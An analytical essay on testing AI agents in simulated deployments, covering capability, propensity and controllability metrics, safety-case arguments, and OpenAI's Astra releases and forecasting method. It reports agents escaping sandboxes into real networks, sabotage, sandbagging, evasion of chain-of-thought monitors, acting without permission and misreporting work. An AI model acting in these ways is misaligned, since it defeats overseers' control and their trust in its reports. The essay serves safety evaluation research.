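# Whether tests in simulated deployments can show that an AI system is controllable as well as capable

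## Simulated deployments and the difference between capability, effect and controllability

A simulated deployment is a test environment that imitates the setting in which people will use an AI system. Some of its parts are real and others are stand-ins. AI companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI run these tests, as does the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. Most of the tests concern agents, which are AI models that carry out a task over many steps by running commands, reading files or sending messages. An agent that can do useful work in a company's network can also do damage there, so it is safer to use a copy of the network to test how much damage it can do.

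A system is a model together with its tools, instructions and safeguards. The same model can be fairly harmless in one system and dangerous in another. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), a review of the companies' published work, gives the example of internet access, which lets a model do more, including more harm, and so calls for different and probably stricter tests. This is one reason to test models in simulated deployments. Another is that some behaviour rarely appears in ordinary use. When Anthropic tested OpenAI's models, it chose difficult, high-stakes simulated situations, often with long exchanges, because these were more likely to reveal behaviour that ordinary pre-release testing with real users would miss.

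A single test can support quite different claims, which are easy to confuse. Suppose an agent breaks into a copy of a company's network. This shows that it can break into networks of that kind. It doesn't show how much worse off a real company would be, since the company may have good backups or may already face attackers who can break in just as well without the agent. The test also doesn't show whether the agent would have stopped if someone had told it to.

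### Five kinds of imitation

Agent tests usually run in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits the files, tools and networks an agent can reach. Sandboxes are less effective at limiting what an agent can infer. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes a trial in which OpenClaw, an open-source agent, worked out the institute's name and a human operator's identity from inside a sandbox, despite countermeasures.

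In a *replica network*, testers set up a group of computers, often virtual ones, with the accounts, shared drives and security holes of an ordinary organisation, and ask the agent to break in. The software is real, so an attack that works on it should work on the same unrepaired software elsewhere. The organisation is imitated, with filler files and machines that no business depends on. Often nobody is defending the network, and it may have no internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* makes isolation from the internet the default for the company's cyber tests, except for a connection to the interface through which software reaches the model. This reduces fidelity (how closely the test matches real use in the respects that affect the result) somewhat, since a real intruder can look things up and download tools. But the company has a clear reason for the precaution.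 Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models reached the internet during such tests and got into the systems of three real organisations.

A *staged workplace* gives the agent a fictional employer, colleagues and documents, along with simulated tools that accept its commands but don't send mail or move money. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, cast four models as research assistants inside an AI laboratory and looked for sabotage of safety research. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, describe models that sabotaged code or assisted fraud while acting as autonomous agents. In these tests, the model makes real choices about invented people and stakes. The tests tend to leave out the hundreds of unrelated messages that come with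 a real job, and their designers decide which dilemma the agent meets. Anthropic concedes that designing such scenarios involves an enormous number of choices, more than one team can explore. A model that misbehaves in a tenth of the runs of one scenario may therefore misbehave at a different rate in other scenarios or in real use.

*Replayed conversations* avoid that difficulty. Testers take recorded exchanges between users and an older model, cut each one off before a reply, and have a new model write that reply. OpenAI calls its version Deployment Simulation. The users' messages are real and, if the sample is fair, appear in roughly the same proportions as in actual use. But the method doesn't show how users would react to the new model's reply, because the next recorded message responds to the old one. This hardly matters when testing a single reply, but it matters a good deal for an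 agent, because each step depends on what the previous command returned.

Testers can fill that gap with *tools imitated by another model*. For example, when the agent issues a command to delete a customer's record, a second language model writes the message that a real database would have sent back. Testers can cover many tools this way without building any of them. But because there is no database, nothing guarantees that the record stays deleted. The second model relies only on the text so far, and may include the record in a response twenty steps later.

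The last kind is the *deliberately weakened sandbox with bait*. Testers leave a flaw in the sandbox and put something useful outside it. Anthropic does this in a test called Siren, where the bait may be an important file, a credential or a service that imitates the internet, according to Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026). The isolation software and its flaw are real, but the bait is fake, and a model that leaves the weak sandbox is still inside a second, sealed one, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) explains. The flaws are deliberately easy to find, so the test measures whether the model chooses to use them, not how skilled it is, as Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* notes.

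### Four things to measure

*Capability* is what a system can do when testers try hard to get its best performance. This effort, called elicitation, may include giving the system more attempts, better tools or clearer instructions. A measured capability is a lower bound, because an agent that fails a task might have succeeded with better elicitation.

*Propensity* is how often a system does something when it could do otherwise. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) was an early paper to divide tests for extreme risks into those that establish whether a model has dangerous capabilities and those that establish whether it tends to apply them harmfully. Its rule of thumb is that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would suffice for extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that its own aims are bad. Evidence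 about propensity becomes relevant afterwards, when the developer wants to release such a model anyway and needs strong assurance that it will behave well.

That scheme has no separate category for control. It lists resistance to being shut down as a bad tendency and breaking out of the local environment as a capability, and it treats limits on a model's use as guardrails for its release. This was reasonable for 2023, but it works less well for agents. Whether somebody can stop an agent depends on both the model's tendencies and the equipment around it, so a tester who looks at only one of them can get the answer wrong.

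*Effect size* is how much an outcome changes when the system acts, compared with the same setting without it. For harm:

effect size = expected harm with the system − expected harm without it

The formula includes a subtraction because much harm would happen anyway. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy reflects the same idea. Its 2023 version, cited in *ANCHOR* (2026), a study of command-line agents, defines catastrophic risk as devastation that an AI model directly causes and that would not have occurred without the model. Each of the two terms in the formula is an average over possible outcomes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) gives the familiar identity that the expected loss from a harmful event equals its probability times the average loss when it occurs. A replica network can help estimate the probability, but the average loss depends on the victim's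 defences, its backups and the value of what it holds, most of which the testers made up or left out.

*Controllability* is how reliably people can interrupt, override and redirect a system and keep it within set limits. The four parts come from Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *Position*, a paper of May 2026 that also introduces ControlBench, a set of 900 risky tasks for agents. In their account:

- A system is *interruptible* if it halts when an authorised person orders a stop. A polite refusal is not enough. The agent must also not carry on by another route, such as a different tool or a second agent to which it hands the job.
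- It is *overridable* if an instruction from a higher authority wins whenever it conflicts with the task.
- It is *redirectable* if people can turn it from one course of action to another while it is working.
- It is *constrainable* if it keeps to stated restrictions on what it may do and where. The set of actions and targets that the instructions permit is the authorized scope.

Li and colleagues add that the system must remain useful when nobody is sending it such orders. The proviso is more important than it looks, since without it the most controllable system would be a computer with the plug pulled out. They count a failure whenever an agent continues along a forbidden path despite an explicit order or restriction, which suggests a simple measure:

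control failure rate = P(the system leaves the limits | limits were stated and an opportunity to leave them existed)

The vertical bar means "given that", and both conditions after it are necessary. If nobody stated a limit, the agent may have overstepped only an unspoken expectation. If the agent had no way out, the fact that it stayed inside is not evidence that it is controllable. Sienicki and Sienicki require that probabilities of this kind be reported with the range of tasks, the system's configuration, the observation period and the criterion of success. Without these details, a control failure rate of 2% does not describe any particular system.

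The condition about stated limits also has a drawback. Anthropic remarks on its engineering blog that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected paths to a goal, often around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. The formula does not count such a detour as a control failure, though the network's owner might well consider it one. Anthropic's remark is also a reason to doubt that control will simply improve along with capability. Sienicki and Sienicki define a "capability–control gap" as the difference between the two, but they say it remains conceptual shorthand because neither has an agreed scale.

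### Restraint and safeguards

A system can stay within its limits because the model itself holds back or because something outside the model stops it. Li and colleagues call these internal and external control. Developers exert internal control mainly by training the model, but they can also steer its output as it writes or adjust its internal activity. External control surrounds the model with filters, monitors and permissions.

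Restraint and safeguards fail in different ways. A model's restraint is a tendency that can give way under an unusual instruction or a long, frustrating task. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) points out that sandboxes, file restrictions and rules on outgoing traffic limit what an agent can reach even when it exceeds its permissions, but these safeguards work only if someone has built them properly. In *SaltBench* (2026), a protocol for testing agents on software work, the documentation for one checking program said that it ran in a sandbox. When the researchers searched the file, they found the comment but no sandbox, and the program had been running without one. In the same project, the sandbox's ban on reading certain files applied to the agent's command line but not to its file-reading tool, which ran outside the sandbox.

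A count of zero escapes is ambiguous, because the agents may have had a way out and not used it, or the safeguards may have blocked them. As *SaltBench* puts it, "an absence of exploitation is not a presence of protection". Testers can separate the model's conduct from the effect of the safeguards by removing one of them. Infobae reports that Siren runs without the safeguards of the finished products in order to measure the conduct of the model itself. The resulting rate therefore applies to the model and not to the product, whose filters might have caught some of the attempts. To measure the safeguards, testers would have somebody attack them as hard as possible, whether or not the model is inclined to.

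### An invented example with two networks

In a hypothetical test, testers build two linked replica networks. They ask an agent to break into the target network, which has 20 machines, and tell it that the neighbouring network, which has 10, is off limits. The agent may find the link if it explores. A filter inspects commands sent across the link and blocks those it recognises as attacks. The testers run the agent ten times.

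| Run | Took the target network | Found the link | Tried to cross | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | stayed inside |
| 2 | yes | yes | yes | entered the neighbour |
| 3 | no | no | – | no opportunity |
| 4 | yes | yes | yes | filter blocked it |
| 5 | yes | yes | no | stayed inside |
| 6 | no | yes | yes | entered the neighbour |
| 7 | yes | yes | no | stayed inside |
| 8 | no | no | – | no opportunity |
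| 9 | yes | yes | yes | entered the neighbour |
| 10 | yes | yes | no | stayed inside |

The second column shows the agent's capability, with seven successes in ten. The agent might manage ten with more time or better tools, so we can say only that it can take over a network like this one at least about seven times in ten.

The target network doesn't matter for measuring the agent's propensity to try to cross. The agent found the link in eight runs and tried to cross in four of them, so it tends to try about half the time when it has the chance.

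To calculate effect size, let harm be the number of machines that somebody must rebuild, and suppose that a successful break-in ruins every machine in the network. The agent broke into the target network of 20 machines with probability 0.7 and the neighbouring network of 10 machines with probability 0.3, so its expected harm is 14 + 3 = 17 machines a run. The testers also ran an ordinary attack program ten times in the same setting without the agent. It broke into the target in five runs and never entered the neighbouring network, for an average harm of 10 machines a run. The effect size is the difference, 7 machines a run, and 3 of those 7 come from the neighbouring network, which the agent should not have entered.

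The control failure rate is three in eight, or 37.5%. Dividing by all ten runs would give 30%, which understates the rate because the system had no opportunity to exceed its limits in runs 3 and 8. The limits held in five of the eight runs, four times because the model held back and once because the filter stopped it. Run 6 was a failure of both capability and control, so an agent can be too weak for its task and still exceed its limits.

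With only eight opportunities, a standard 95% confidence interval around three in eight runs from roughly 9% to 76%, so these records could come from a fairly obedient system or a very disobedient one. A less capable agent that never found the link would have had no opportunities, so its control failure rate would be zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Recording that rate as 0% would wrongly imply that the agent had shown restraint.

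Measuring capability and control in the same runs also creates a problem. To find out what the agent can do, testers should urge it on. But an instruction to get in by any means may also push it across the link, and a gentler one may hide its real ability. The wording affects both measurements, and readers who don't have it cannot tell by how much. The ten runs also test only one of the four parts of controllability, whether the agent keeps to limits. To learn whether it is interruptible, the testers would have to order it to stop halfway through an attack and watch what it did next, and nobody gave such an order in these runs.

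## The view that measuring capability is enough

Measuring only capability avoids the difficulty of measuring capability and control in the same runs. If an agent can't break into a network however hard it tries, nobody needs to know whether it would obey an instruction to stay out. Safety researchers call this an inability argument. It is one kind of safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues wrote in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) that AI developers were relying mainly on inability arguments to show that their systems could not cause a catastrophe.

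### How the argument works

In its simplest form the argument has two premises. Causing a certain harm requires a certain capability, and tests that tried hard to bring out that capability did not find it. It follows that the system cannot cause the harm, whatever it tends to do. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, break this reasoning into smaller steps. Applied to an invented case, an agent that might attack a power company, the steps are roughly these:

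1. A red team, whose members play the attacker, lists the ways in which the agent or its users could black out a city if nothing restrained them.
2. The team designs proxy tasks, such as breaking into a small replica network. An agent that fails these should also be unable to carry out the real attacks.
3. The agent fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning, which is extra training on the tasks themselves, for example on records of people doing them.
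4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the agent has.
5. The agent will go on failing even if it learns or somebody modifies it while it is in use.
6. The red team is about as good at thinking up attacks as the users and the agent are.

The agent's failure on the proxy tasks is the only step that is a test result, and most of the others are judgements about whether we can infer anything from that failure about a real power company.

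The great attraction of the argument is that it needs no assumption about the model's motives. Balesni and colleagues apply it to scheming, in which a system covertly pursues aims that its developers don't share. The risk is a product of two factors:

P(harm through scheming) = P(scheming) × P(harm | scheming)

The probability that a system is scheming is hard to measure, because a scheming system would try to look well behaved. Capability tests give evidence about the other factor, the probability that a scheming system would succeed. If even a determined schemer would succeed less than once in 10,000 deployments, the product of the two probabilities is below 1 in 10,000 even if the system is certain to scheme. The same reasoning covers malicious users, since they can't get a system to do something it is incapable of doing.

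The argument also depends on fewer conditions holding in the future. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives a sample inability claim and a corresponding control claim. The inability claim is that a system cannot cause serious harm, however people modify or use it. The control claim is that the system could cause serious harm but restrictions prevent it, and that nobody will modify the system to get round them or steal its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Somebody has to maintain all of those conditions for as long as the system exists.

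The same paper, however, offers training a model to refuse dangerous requests as support for the inability claim. This confuses refusing to do something with being unable to do it. A model that refuses to write an attack program may still be able to write one, and fine-tuning can remove the refusal. Clymer and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which the system must be too weak to be dangerous even if its developer published it with every restriction removed.

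The argument also depends on the system having tried during the test, though not on what it wants when people use it. If the system deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging, it would look incapable. Fine-tuning is meant to rule this out, so the argument depends heavily on whether fine-tuning brings out hidden ability.

### An inability case for scheming

Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind make an argument of this kind in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. Their main claim is that current models could not cause severe harm even if they were misaligned, meaning that they had aims their developers did not intend. They argue that a schemer would need two abilities.

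Stealth is the ability to reason about oversight and get around it. Phuong and colleagues think a schemer would need it at the level of the top 5% of people. They reason that companies already oversee their employees, through code review and security monitoring for example, and that this has stopped all but the most skilled from sabotaging the company or taking it over. Situational awareness is a model's grasp of what it is and where it is running, and its ability to use that knowledge. They think a schemer would need only a basic level of this.

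Since a schemer needs both stealth and situational awareness, it is enough to show that a model lacks one of them. Phuong and colleagues built five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. Their safety case holds for a model and its immediate successors if the model passes fewer than four of the stealth tests *or* fewer than nine of the awareness tests. A model that passed all five stealth tests and eight awareness tests would still count as safe. This rule is generous, and it is justified only if a schemer really needs both abilities.

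Each stealth test gives the model an official task, a secret task and oversight to evade. In one, the model is an assistant with access to a user's email and must make the user miss a meeting, then hide the evidence. In another, it helps a person choose between job applicants while secretly promoting the worse one. The awareness tests put an agent on a simulated Linux computer belonging to a user, with an obstacle that nobody mentions. For instance, the agent may need a database tool that is switched off, and must discover this and switch it back on by editing its own configuration file. Because the instructions tell the model to be stealthy or to break rules, the tests measure its ability to do so rather than its inclination.

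The team tested seven models: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Pro and Deep Think, GPT-4o, OpenAI o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. The most capable models passed two of the five stealth tests and three of the eleven awareness tests, well short of both limits. The detailed results also show Deep Think passing a third stealth test, on breaking customer-service rules without getting caught, which is missing from the total in the text. Even with that test included, no single model passed more than two stealth tests.

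In the hiring test, people working alone chose the better applicant 97% of the time. With a sabotaging assistant, they chose the worse one in 56% of sessions when the saboteur was Gemini 2.5 Flash, 46% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 35% with a human researcher. The differences between the saboteurs were not statistically significant. Phuong and colleagues attribute the models' strong results partly to speed, since people relied less on a slow assistant, and they found no sophisticated strategy in the transcripts. On the test with the missed meeting, most models scored below 20 out of 100, compared with 76 for the best human participants. The models usually found the important email, but none of them cleaned up the log afterwards.

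Every model failed every attempt at four of the eleven awareness tests. But when the researchers told the agents about the configuration files, the agents succeeded much more often. They could make the changes but had mostly failed to notice that they needed to. This fits the claim that they lacked awareness, but it also means the inability could easily disappear in a real workplace, which might well have a manual that explains the configuration.

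The pass marks are somewhat arbitrary, as Phuong and colleagues acknowledge. They wanted to compare models with the top 5% of people but had too few participants, only five in two of the tests, so they used the top half. Still, the result holds under other reasonable pass marks. For example, lowering the pass mark for awareness from a 20% success rate to 10% raises the best score only from three tests to four.

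Elicitation is a more serious weakness. Phuong and colleagues looked for good prompts for the Gemini models, reused them for the others and did not fine-tune any model on the tests. They also took no measures against sandbagging. By the standard of Clymer and colleagues, the argument therefore lacks the step that would make it independent of the model's motives. The choice of proxy tasks is easier to defend. The tests were made easy on purpose so that failing them would be good evidence of inability, although passing them would not show that a model is dangerous.

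The team expected models to improve soon, and later evidence suggests that they have. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, when told to, could underperform on tests without its monitors noticing, and could sometimes evade them on sabotage tasks. Those monitors read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. The monitors in the DeepMind tests had no access to it. OpenAI notes that it had instructed the model to evade monitoring. That is a reasonable caveat about whether the model would do so unprompted, but it doesn't help an inability argument, which is supposed to hold even for a model that is trying. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, is better at evading such monitoring in some tests. These findings don't show how newer models would score on the DeepMind tests, but they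 are a good reason not to apply the conclusion from those tests to the models of late 2026.

### Thresholds

Companies turn inability arguments into rules by setting capability thresholds. A developer can argue that a model below the threshold is too weak to do the harm, but needs a different argument for a model above it. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, expected inability arguments to dominate early safety cases. As models crossed more thresholds, they expected developers to have to show instead that dangerous capabilities would not lead to unacceptable harm.

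OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks capabilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Its two levels are High and Critical. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems, without human intervention.
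- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

A model at this level needs stronger safeguards both during development and before release. Under the framework, OpenAI may release the model once it judges that the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. These rules may change, since OpenAI is rewriting the framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). But the company still used the same levels for the models it released in November.

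Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also ties safeguards to capability thresholds. It has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons: CB-1, which concerns help with known weapons, and CB-2, which concerns help with novel ones. A model that crosses a threshold needs stronger protection against misuse and against theft of its weights. Because the thresholds are separate, a developer can argue both that safeguards keep people from using a model to make known weapons and that the same model is too weak to help with novel ones.

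OpenAI's biology tests illustrate how developers set such thresholds. For one test of Critical capability, on coronavirus entry into cells, OpenAI set an indicative threshold of 0.75 after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.42, and a "helpful-only" version, which OpenAI uses so that refusals don't hide ability, scored 0.45. Both scores are well below the threshold, but OpenAI acknowledges that setting one for this task is difficult.

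A score on a proxy task can also depend on something unrelated to biology. OpenAI has retired a test in which models had to pick out which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target. The models weren't supposed to know that only one would, but some early versions of the model worked it out from a setting in the test environment whose name included "single_true". A leak like this makes a model look more capable than it is, so it wouldn't produce a false finding of inability.

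### GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August 2026 that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, which was then unreleased. This is how the burden of proof should work in an inability argument. The developer has to show that a capability is absent, and failing to do so is already a reason for precautions.

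By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so. It based the decision on more than benchmark scores. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, but OpenAI suspected that training data had inflated the score. In one task Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and used that. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended, and Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

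OpenAI's experts also set Astra to work on widely used, well-protected software and gave it no hints. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a browser, but the experts then found that this build lacked some of the usual protections. Adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours. In tests by Irregular, an outside security firm, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but made no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Success evidently depends on how hardened the target is. Outsiders can't easily judge how hardened OpenAI's targets were, because the company has withheld the products' names and detailed configurations in case they are still vulnerable.

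OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, at first to a limited set of organisations. It had promised in *Path to Astra* (2026) to limit the most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, with wider access for defensive work to follow. The capability finding showed that Astra needed safeguards but could not show whether those safeguards were good enough, and OpenAI used other evidence for that. The company distinguishes harm by malicious users from harm by a model that acts without authorisation. For malicious users, it reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

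To test for unauthorised action, OpenAI gave the models very hard tasks and left tempting targets outside their authorised scope. GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 48% for Sol in what appears to be the same test. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* notes that AISI's simulations were less reassuring about Astra.

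Capability tests are relevant to control. OpenAI gave its models 22 challenges based on software like that in its own internal systems, including the programs that filter outgoing traffic. Astra broke 10 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol broke one. OpenAI surrounds these components with further layers of protection. A capability test is a good way to find out whether a safeguard that held against last year's model still holds against this year's, but it doesn't show whether the model would try to break it.

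### The decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra

At the end of September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, which retells a *Wall Street Journal* report, describes the model as better than its predecessors at finishing demanding tasks without help. But it did worse than GPT-6 Astra on tests of whether it did what people wanted. It went ahead with work without asking permission, sometimes tried to use outside tools and services when that might have been unsafe, and was not always honest about what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

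GPT-6 Astra had reached OpenAI's highest cyber level and gone on sale, but OpenAI held back its successor because of how that model behaved. None of the reasons it gave concerned a capability threshold. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and stopping it from giving up lazily when it meets an obstacle. A capability test would tend to give a higher score to the model that doesn't give up, whether it gets past the obstacle by skill or by ignoring a restriction.

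OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), it succeeded in 53.5% of attempts on OpenAI's test of recent browser flaws, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. It is again at the Critical level in cybersecurity, and it is the first model OpenAI has released to the public at the High level for AI self-improvement. OpenAI tightened the default limits on riskier cyber requests so much that the new model, although more capable, is less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work.

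OpenAI itself now asks for more than capability measurements. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before it reaches the public. The company also says it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

It is less clear how much evidence would be enough. OpenAI has apparently not published how often GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its authority or misreported its work, or what rate would have been acceptable. GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but when reporting on its work it more often left out obstacles it had met, which is close to one of the faults that kept GPT-6.1 from release. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell whether the new model is much more honest than the one OpenAI withheld or whether the company accepted a lower standard.

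## The view that realistic simulation can also show control

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes Deployment Simulation, a method that replays recorded conversations to forecast how often a new model will misbehave. The company makes this forecast before release and can compare it with the model's behavior once people are using it.

The best argument that a simulated deployment can show control as well as capability comes from comparing its forecasts with what happens after release. Readers usually have to trust that a test is realistic. But if a developer registers a forecast of how often a new model will mislead its users, and the rate after release is close, then the simulation was realistic enough for that purpose, however artificial its parts. If this happens for many kinds of behaviour and several models in a row, it is reasonable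 to rely on the next forecast. Failures of control also happen at some rate, so a method that forecasts rates well should be able to forecast those too.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), who developed the method, make a weaker claim. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, they offer it as a way to forecast misbehaviour in ordinary use, and they still want stress tests for rare and severe failures. But their results are the natural place to look for support for the claim that simulation can show control, because they include both forecasts and outcomes.

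### From recorded conversations to a forecast

The method has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the model now in use, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Discard the old model's reply and have the candidate model (the one the developer is thinking of releasing) write a new one.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before, and add any important ones to the list.
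4. Give a grader, which is another language model, fixed instructions for recognising each kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies that it marks is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real replies and compare the rates.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Around 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and 200,000 from each of three earlier models, GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The sample excludes business customers, developers who connect to the models directly, and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts cover only part of what people do with these models.

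The team tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime. The other nine mostly concern honesty, and include inventing a tool's results and falsely claiming to have finished a task.

### The forecasts and the outcomes

The team measures a forecast's error as a ratio, so that missing by half and missing by double count equally:

error factor = the larger of (forecast ÷ actual rate) and (actual rate ÷ forecast)

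OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.4 would produce hateful content in 25.1 of every 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 39.0. The error factor is 39.0 ÷ 25.1, or about 1.55, where 1 would be a perfect forecast. This was a typical error, since the median over all the forecasts was 1.5.

The results for five of the 20 behaviours, in cases per 100,000 replies, give an idea of the range:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use | Error factor |
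|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04 |
| Claiming unfinished work was done | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 | 1.09 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.55 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

GPT-5.4 lied about tools roughly three times as often as GPT-5.2, and the simulation predicted the new rate almost exactly. One of the faults that kept GPT-6.1 Astra from release was dishonesty about its own work, so a forecast like this would help a developer decide whether to release a model.

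The worst case is calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do a sum while behaving as though it had searched for something. This first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the team's automated search later found it in a simulation of that model. That is a good sign, but it was the only new misbehaviour the team knew of in these releases. For GPT-5.4, the simulation greatly underestimated the rate of calculator hacking. Assuming no change from GPT-5.2 would have been much more accurate.

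That simple guess was about as accurate as the simulation overall. The published rates imply that it too had a median error of about 1.5 for GPT-5.4. On the statistical score that the team had registered, the simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories but no better on average. The simulation was better at detecting large changes. It came closer than the simple guess in 8 of the 11 categories where the actual rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where the rate moved less. Developers most need to know about large changes, though nobody can tell before release which rates will change that much.

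The simulation also did well at predicting whether a rate would go up or down. There were 13 large changes across three releases and nine kinds of harmful content, and the simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92%). Challenging Prompts, a set of recorded prompts that had made earlier models misbehave and that OpenAI uses in its system cards, got it right in 7 (54%).

Three of the challenging prompts' six misses concerned extremist content, where every model scored zero, so the prompts predicted no change. Without those three cases, the simulation was right 9 times out of 10 and the challenging prompts 7 times. For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the challenging prompts 9 times. The evidence that the simulation is better therefore comes from a handful of cases, although a test on which every model scores zero is not much use for spotting a change.

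The argument for trusting the forecasts also depends on the team having made them before it saw the outcomes. The team registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes, so it could not have fitted the forecasts to them. The GPT-5.4 figures above come from the April forecasts, and those for earlier models are retrospective.

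The March forecasts scored better than the challenging prompts in 7 of 9 categories, a lead that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.13). The April forecasts led in 8 of 9 (p = 0.006). The team then found a mistake in how it had calculated the rival forecasts, and correcting it reduced the lead to 6 of 9 (p = 0.047). Because they made the correction after seeing the outcomes, Williams and colleagues say that nobody should treat the result as confirmatory. They deserve credit for publishing all three versions, but their only forecasts from before a release gave an inconclusive result.

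### Fidelity and changing prompts

A forecast can go wrong because the simulation differs from the real product or because users change what they ask. To separate the two causes, the team simulated GPT-5.4 again, using conversations from the period when it was in use. Any remaining gap between the simulated and actual rates must come from differences between the simulation and the real product. The two simulations of GPT-5.4 differ only in their conversations, so comparing them isolates the effect of changed prompts.

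The simulation's poor fidelity caused the largest errors. Without it, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect this was mainly because the simulation generated replies through different software from the live product. OpenAI has since fixed this mismatch. This is encouraging because engineers can fix errors caused by software, unlike those caused by users changing their habits.

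It is less clear how well the method would work for a much more capable model. The models in the study were fairly similar, and people presumably used them in similar ways. The team warns that its results don't show that the forecasts would stay accurate after a sudden jump in capability. Someone who discovers that a new model can run a company's network by itself may make requests that don't appear in any recorded conversation.

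The actual rate of misbehaviour also changed over time, often more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. OpenAI's own updates to the models' instructions may have caused some of this variation. The team now thinks it should have sampled only the most recent conversations, which would probably have been more like the later ones.

### Agents and imitated tools

Most worries about control concern agents. These are harder to simulate than chat because one task may involve hundreds of commands, each of which needs a realistic response. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems would avoid this problem, but it could cause the harm the developer is trying to forecast.

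OpenAI therefore has another model imitate the tools. Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. The agent had originally run on GPT-5.4, and the team replayed the end of each task with GPT-5.5. The imitating model had several aids:

- the record of the original run, including any tools that had failed
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands
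- a database of past commands and the responses to them
- access to network services that allowed it to read but not to change anything

The team tested whether the imitation was convincing by giving a third model, called a discriminator, the real and simulated endings in random order and asking which was real. If the discriminator couldn't tell them apart, it would choose the simulated one half the time. It chose the simulated ending in 11.6% of cases when the imitating model had none of these aids and in 49.5% when it had all of them.

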